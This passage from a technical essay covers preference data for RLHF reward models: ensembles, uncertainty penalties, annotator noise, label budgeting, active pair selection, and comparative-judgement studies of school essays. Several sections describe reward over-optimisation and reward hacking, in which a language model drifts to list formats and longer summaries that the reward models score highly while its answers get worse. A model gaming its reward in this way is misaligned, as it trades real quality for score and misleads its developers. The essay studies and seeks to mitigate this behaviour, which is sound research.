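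The comparison covered models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but lost to an ensemble on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs was a much better base than a general one. All the methods had small calibration errors, but this is weak evidence that the confidence bounds are well calibrated, because the measure penalises bounds that are too narrow and not those that are too wide.

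### Does penalising uncertain scores help?

Xbox Live ranked players by μ − 3σ, their estimated skill minus three standard deviations, to keep lucky beginners off the top of the leaderboard. A developer can score responses the same way to try to prevent over-optimisation, in which a language model's scores keep rising while its answers get worse.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several penalties in use are versions of one formula:

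cautious score = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over the possible values of the reward r. A very large β gives the ordinary mean, and a very small β gives the lowest value. If r is normally distributed, the result is its mean minus 1/(2β) times its variance.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two at −1. The mean is 1.4. With β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.43 and the normal version gives 0.60. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −0.60, but the normal version gives −1.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues, who report no experiments, still recommend the normal version for small ensembles because five models are too few to estimate anything beyond a variance. Even the variance estimate from five models has a typical error of 71%.

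Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and turned each into five reward models with different seeds. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but reward models built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

The team then used the reward models to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model, trained on the same data, to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones.

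| Used to pick the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five from the same original model | 87.3% |
| Five from different original models | 90.0% |

These figures are for ensembles that averaged the scores. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average usually made little difference, and taking the lowest score did worse overall. So most of the benefit came from averaging out individual errors, and little from penalising uncertainty.

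In reinforcement learning, ensembles made over-optimisation rarer but did not eliminate it. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries became twice as long. All five reward models gave higher scores to these changes, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the data.

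The five models resemble five Glicko rating lists computed from the same games. If nobody from a closed pool has played an outsider, the pool's ratings can be wrong in the same way on all five lists.

Choosing the reward model with the lowest test loss isn't a reliable safeguard either. In the experiments of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while some with lower losses did. That paper's conclusions about ensembles were also more favourable, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it used synthetic labels.

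Later work has tried to make ensemble members differ more, or to measure distance from the data directly. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that adjusted weights throughout the network resisted over-optimisation better than ensembles that differed only in the last layer. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) estimates the uncertainty in such adjustments from the curvature of the likelihood. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reviews this method and reports that it reduced over-optimisation when a developer picked the best of several answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose features lie far from those of the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. This could catch an error that an ensemble misses because all its members share it, but it also penalises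 good answers of a new kind.

A penalty can't replace a prior. Zhu and colleagues calculated an error margin from the Laplacian of the comparison graph and subtracted it from maximum likelihood scores. The fit still led to over-optimisation, probably because the scores could grow without limit, and subtracting a finite margin from such scores makes little difference.

### A careless annotator or a real disagreement?

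Suppose 70% of the labels for a pair of responses, A and B, would favour A. This could happen because everyone prefers A but clicks on the wrong answer 30% of the time, or because 70% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake.

| Chance that | Everyone prefers A, 30% slips | 70% prefer A, no slips |
|---|---|---|
| One label favours A | 70% | 70% |
| Two people give the same answer | 58% | 58% |
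| One person gives the same answer twice | 58% | 100% |

Telling the two cases apart requires the same person to judge the pair again without remembering the first answer. A single label isn't enough, and neither is any number of labels from different people.

The two cases need different treatment. If the 30% are slips, A is better for everyone and the fitted gap of 0.85 logits is too small. If they are real preferences, the gap is right, but a language model that always gives answer A will disappoint three people in ten. Iterative data smoothing can overrule a dissenting label in both cases, and so can averaging the three most similar judgements of each pair, as Wang and colleagues did.

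*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures disagreement within an ensemble and variation among annotators separately, and uses both to discount rewards. With 10% to 30% added noise, this method kept safety violations near zero, while violations under the other methods rose almost in proportion to the noise. But measuring variation among annotators requires several labels per item, and as the table shows, that variation doesn't reveal its cause.

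A predicted variance has the same limitation. If the gap averages 2 logits but varies between people with a standard deviation of 2.8, A has about a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 1 logit for everyone gives about the same chance, so the labels for that pair fit both descriptions equally well.

Statisticians can model disagreement by assuming several groups of people, each with its own Bradley–Terry strengths. If half of the annotators prefer A by 3 logits and the other half prefer B by 3 logits, the overall chance that A is chosen is 50%, the same as if every annotator were indifferent. Fang and colleagues call these mixture models "notoriously difficult to analyze". Bradley and Terry could see that their two pork judges disagreed because they had a series of judgements from each. With one label per pair, a similar check is possible only if the dataset records who gave each label and each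 annotator's tastes show up in features that many pairs share.

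## Where should the next preference label go?

A developer who can afford 10,000 more labels can use them for new prompts, pairs that already have a label, extra responses to each prompt, or comparisons between parts of the data that nobody has yet compared with each other. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at ten seconds to five minutes, so 10,000 labels would cost $1,000 to $7,000. The choice of pairs can matter more than their number. In the same project, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs, 1.8% of a larger collection, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

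### Four labels for one prompt

Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, about equally good, and the budget allows four comparisons. One label estimates the difference between two responses with a variance of 4 squared logits, and these variances combine like electrical resistances, as in the effective resistance of a chess schedule. The table compares two ways to use the four labels.

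| Gap | A–B twice and C–D twice | A ring: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | 2 | 3 |
| B–C, D–A | undetermined | 3 |
| A–C, B–D | undetermined | 4 |

In the ring, two neighbours are connected by a direct label (4) in parallel with a chain of three labels (12), which gives 1/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3. Two opposite responses are connected by two parallel chains of two labels (8 each), which gives 1/(1/8 + 1/8) = 4.

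The ring measures two gaps less precisely but makes the other four measurable. It is therefore the better design for a table of ratings, unless the developer cares only about the two doubled pairs. The variances are useful only for comparing the designs, though. With a single label on each link, the ring has a finite maximum likelihood fit only if every response beats the next one around the ring, which happens one time in eight.

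### New prompts or more labels per prompt?

The resistance calculation matters much less for a reward model, which can use shared features to predict the gap between A and C even when no chain of labels connects them. The model needs enough variety in its labels to learn which features matter and whether they matter in the same way for other prompts.

Suppose that adding an example improves a response by some average amount, but the amount varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Each label compares two nearly equal responses that differ by one example. With N labels spread evenly over m prompts, the estimated average effect has a variance of

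0.5²/m + 4/N

More labels on the same prompts reduce only the second term. With 4,000 labels, the standard errors are as follows:

| Prompts | Labels per prompt | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.161 |

In this calculation, labeling a new prompt each time is always better, but collecting four labels per prompt is almost as good. But if the effect varied by 2 logits between prompts, going from one label per prompt to four would raise the standard error from 0.045 to 0.071. The developer therefore has to weigh how much people's preferences depend on the prompt against how quickly annotators can give several labels once they have read it.

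### Ranking several responses

OpenAI's InstructGPT project reduced annotators' reading in 2022 by asking them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses gives the results of six pairwise comparisons, and the annotator reads four texts instead of the twelve in six separate pairs.

Ranking four responses gives six pairwise results, but these provide less information than six independent labels could. Four responses have only 24 possible orders, so a ranking provides at most 4.6 bits, while six independent labels could provide six. If the annotator misunderstood the prompt, the same misunderstanding can also affect all six results. OpenAI found that reward models overfitted within one pass over the data when it trained them on the results as separate examples, so it kept all the comparisons from a prompt together in one training step.

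Annotators for *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from existing datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Where a prompt had only two answers, the researchers added a third from a randomly chosen strong model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. The third answer adds two comparisons and text from a new source, but the groups of three are still not connected to each other.

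Extra responses don't always improve the trained model. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, DPO did slightly worse with rankings of all four UltraFeedback responses than with pairs.

### Asking about the same pair again

A second label on a pair measures the same feature differences as the first. A label on a new pair with similar differences would be just as informative about the weights, and it would also test whether the weights hold for other text. Repeat labels are therefore usually less useful for training than labels on new pairs. They are more useful for measuring how noisy the labels are.

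In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged 75 comparisons again in a second session and preferred the same response in 68% of cases. If everyone had a settled preference and slipped at random, a 20% slip rate would explain this, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The true rate of outright reversals may be lower, since people could also answer that the two responses were about the same. Agreement was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the strong preferences, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out the harder cases.

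Repeat labels are also valuable in a test set. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model scores only 80%. A majority of three independent labels would be right about 90% of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,500 pairs with four labels each, and trains on one randomly chosen label per pair while testing on the majority vote. The single training label was meant to imitate ordinary preference data, so the paper doesn't show whether four labels on each pair would have been better for training than one label on four times as many pairs.

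Filtering by agreement increases the number of judgements needed for each usable label. Wang and colleagues discarded about a third of their pairs, so each label they trained on took more than four judgements. They also gave clear pairs more weight without collecting extra labels, by multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. A "much better" label then has the same effect as if it were repeated three times. This weighting raised the reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%.

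It also matters how labels are divided among annotators. When *ResponseRank* needed a smaller training set, it added annotators one at a time, each with all of their comparisons. A random sample could have left some people with a single comparison, which is too little to learn how that person judges. Annotators also need some pairs in common. Otherwise, two people may seem to disagree only because they saw different responses.

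### Comparing answers to different prompts

Labels that compare answers to different prompts would determine the prompt offsets, and Sun and colleagues tested whether such labels also produce better reward models. In one design, each label compared two answers to the same prompt, and in the other, it compared answers to two randomly chosen prompts. As in their test of classifiers, a stronger reward model simulated the labels, and the trained reward models picked the best of 500 answers. The tests used the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, up to 40,000 labels, and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each in an original and a fine-tuned version.

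Labels that compared answers to different prompts led to substantially better picks, as scored by the simulated labeller. To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked answers and the other pairing the best with the worst. When the paired answers were similar, the usual same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. Most of this advantage disappeared when the answers were very different. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in score as the middle-ranked ones, so same-prompt labels may well have the same problem in ordinary datasets.

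Larger score gaps are a likely explanation for the gain. The simulated labeller chose the higher-scoring answer more often when the gap was wide, so the same number of labels contained fewer errors. Learning the prompt offsets can't directly explain the gain, because they don't affect which of 500 answers to one prompt scores highest.

Human annotators may not behave like this, because someone choosing between a good recipe and a mediocre proof may find the question hard to understand, however large the difference in quality. Sun and colleagues argue informally that comparisons across prompts should be easier, since two randomly chosen answers usually differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt. This assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the gap in quality, and not on how alike the answers are. The simulation can't test that assumption, since a reward model can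 put any two answers on its scale. If the model learned from same-prompt comparisons, as is usual, its scores across prompts were never checked against human judgement.

Annotators might also favour answers to easy questions, which are more often completely right. Examiners have successfully compared answers to different exam questions, but usually within one school subject, where they share an idea of good work. A developer could include a few hundred comparisons between answers to different prompts, ask the same annotators to repeat them later, and check whether their choices are as consistent as on ordinary pairs. If the real benefit is a wider range of quality, it would be simpler to choose more varied answers to the same prompt.

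### Close contests or clear winners?

Chess theory suggests labelling close pairs, because a game gives the most information, p(1 − p), when the players are equal. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, develop this idea for preference data by calculating a confidence interval for each pair's score gap. A pair with an interval from 1 to 5 logits needs no more labels because the winner is already clear, while a pair with a narrower interval, from −0.3 to 0.5, still needs more. Zhao and Jun's methods needed fewer labels than earlier ones on both real and simulated data.

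Zhao and Jun want to predict the right winner for every pair, which directs effort to the closest contests. If each pair's gap were estimated only from that pair's own labels, a gap of 0.1 logits would need about 1,600 labels to put the estimate two standard errors from zero, and a gap of one logit would need about 20. Yet a language model does little harm when it gives the slightly worse of two nearly equal answers.

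*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) recommends almost the opposite. Its system collects answers to each prompt from a pool of 30 open-weight models and uses an ensemble to predict each answer's score and uncertainty. One of its two methods labels the pair whose scores could plausibly differ most. The other draws a random score for each answer from its predicted range and pairs the highest with the lowest. The system retrains the ensemble after every batch of labels, so its choices should improve.

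These methods matched or beat older ways of building a dataset with as little as a sixth of the labels, and needed only one comparison per prompt. They also did better than a method that labels the pair with the most uncertain outcome. But a large language model supplied the labels, so the reduction in labels could differ with human annotators.

Shared features explain part of the disagreement. If two responses differ by x in a feature with weight w, their label provides

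x² × p(1 − p)

units of information about w. In a table of ratings x is always 1, so only closeness matters. In a reward model, a larger difference in the feature makes the label more informative until the result becomes too predictable. The best gap between the two scores turns out to be 2.4 logits, at which the favourite wins 92% of the time. A label on such a pair is about seven times as informative as one on a pair with a gap of half a logit. At 6 logits, the information falls to a fifth of its maximum.

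This calculation assumes that the responses differ in only one respect. The most informative pairs have large differences that nearly cancel out, such as a long, accurate answer against a short one with a small error. These pairs are close contests, as Zhao and Jun recommend, and their labels show how people trade one quality against another. Two nearly identical responses are just as close, but a label on them gives the model very little information.

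### Adaptive pairing and school essays

Schools have already tried choosing comparisons this way. In comparative judgement, teachers decide which of two essays is better, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns their choices into marks. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reports that No More Marking, the largest platform, asks schools for 20 comparisons per essay. That means 1,000 judgements for 100 essays, since each judgement covers two. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) concludes from 101 sets of judgements that ten comparisons for every item are generally enough.

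The usual measure of success is

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

A value of 1 means that the differences between the scores are entirely real, and 0 means that they are entirely error.

A British project called e-scape used adaptive pairing to assess 357 pupils' design portfolios. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, explains that the software used the Swiss system from chess for the first four rounds, pairing portfolios that had the same number of points. After that, it paired portfolios about 0.67 logits apart, a gap that makes the better one a 2-to-1 favourite. The judges compared fewer than 6% of the possible pairs, but the final scores had a reliability of 0.95, calculated from a standard deviation of almost 3 logits and a typical standard error of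 0.67.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate measured reliability. Even random data could produce a reliability above 0.8.

This would happen even if the judges tossed coins. Under Swiss pairing, an essay that wins its first four tosses has beaten opponents with zero, one, two and three earlier wins. The fit treats the later opponents as strong, although they were only lucky, and gives the winner extra credit. The scores spread out, which raises the variance in the formula and makes luck look like real differences.

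Critics objected that Bramley's simulations were unrealistic, so he and a colleague had examiners judge the same 150 English essays with both adaptive and random pairing. Each essay received about 14 judgements with adaptive pairing and about 13 with random pairing. Hamilton and Tawn later refitted these results with several kinds of penalty. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in logits.

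| Method of fitting | Adaptive pairing | Random pairing | All judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally published | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Penalty based on each essay's win rate | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Fictitious results against one average essay | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Fictitious results against every other essay | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |

Adaptive pairing had stretched the original scale to about three times its proper width. The penalty based on win rates, which No More Marking appears to use, hardly helps, because adaptive pairing brings most essays' win rates close to 50%. Adding fictitious results against every other essay, half of them losses, works better. An essay rated far above the rest is expected to win nearly all of these contests, so the losses lower its score even if it won only half of its real comparisons.

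The adaptive session's reported reliability of 0.97 fell to 0.84 after a correction for the stretched scale, compared with 0.72 for random pairing. Adaptive pairing may therefore still have been more efficient, although the scores from random pairing agreed slightly better with outside measures of the pupils' work. Kinnear and colleagues found the same pattern across more sessions. Among those with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it.

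The software's developers had also noticed that when two teams judged the same International Baccalaureate essays, the reliability was 0.95 but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. To address this, they kept paired items at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart and required 12 to 15 rounds before trusting the reliability figure. Kimbell reports that Bramley accepted this but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the trouble.

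The information formula gives his point some support. At a gap of 1.5 logits, a comparison provides 60% of the information of an evenly matched one, and at 2.5 logits only 28%. If the essays' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 logits, which Bramley considers realistic, random pairs provide about 50% on average. The repair therefore loses most of the gain expected from adaptive pairing.

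Developers who select preference pairs adaptively face a similar risk because they use the model's own estimates to choose the evidence for those estimates. Testing the model on randomly chosen pairs, labelled by different people, avoids judging it by the spread of its own scores. Even then, more labels may not produce agreement. In three of the tests Kinnear and colleagues examined, ordinary people compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Each product had more than 100 comparisons, but reliability stayed below 0.8, probably because tastes differed.

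### Rounds of labelling as rating pools

Preference data usually arrive in rounds. Between rounds, a developer may rewrite the guidelines, hire new annotators or replace the model that writes the responses. If the rounds share no items, they resemble closed pools in chess, and some changes are impossible to detect.

Suppose annotators prefer the longer response 65% of the time in the first round and 50% of the time in the second. Their taste for length may have weakened, or the new model's longer answers may contain more padding. The two explanations fit the labels equally well. The old labels are out of date under the first explanation but still valid under the second, so the developer needs to know which explanation is right before combining the rounds.

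Mixing old pairs into the new round would show whether the annotators' preferences have changed. With 200 repeated pairs, the change in how often annotators prefer the longer response has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so a real shift of 15 points would probably stand out. At the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, these labels would cost at most $140. But the repeated pairs must involve whatever has changed, since pairs of poems won't reveal the effect of new guidelines on medical advice.

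To measure how much the model has improved, the developer also needs anchor responses. These are stored answers that annotators compare with new answers to the same prompts in every round. Suppose the old model's answers beat the anchors 50% of the time in the first round, and the new model's beat them 60% of the time in the second, an apparent improvement of 0.41 logits. If the second round's annotators also compare the old answers with the anchors, and the old answers now win 55% of the time, about half of that apparent improvement comes from a change in the annotators.

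Many anchors of different kinds are safer than one. If one response provides all the links, any peculiarity of that response affects every comparison between the rounds.

Exam boards traditionally link two versions of a test through questions that appear on both papers or students who take both, according to RM Compare's *Using Comparative Judgement to keep exam grades fair when tests change*. Kimbell notes that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, has also piloted the use of experts' comparisons to help keep standards constant. In Arena's rankings, fixed models such as Mixtral 8x7B have a similar role to the shared questions.

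The need for anchors depends on who supplies the labels. A fixed language-model judge, like the one Melikidze and colleagues used, applies the same standards to every batch, with the same errors. Human annotators' standards are harder to keep constant. The work on *Skywork-Reward-V2* lasted about nine months, and more people joined after the first stage, so standards could have shifted even with fewer than 20 annotators.
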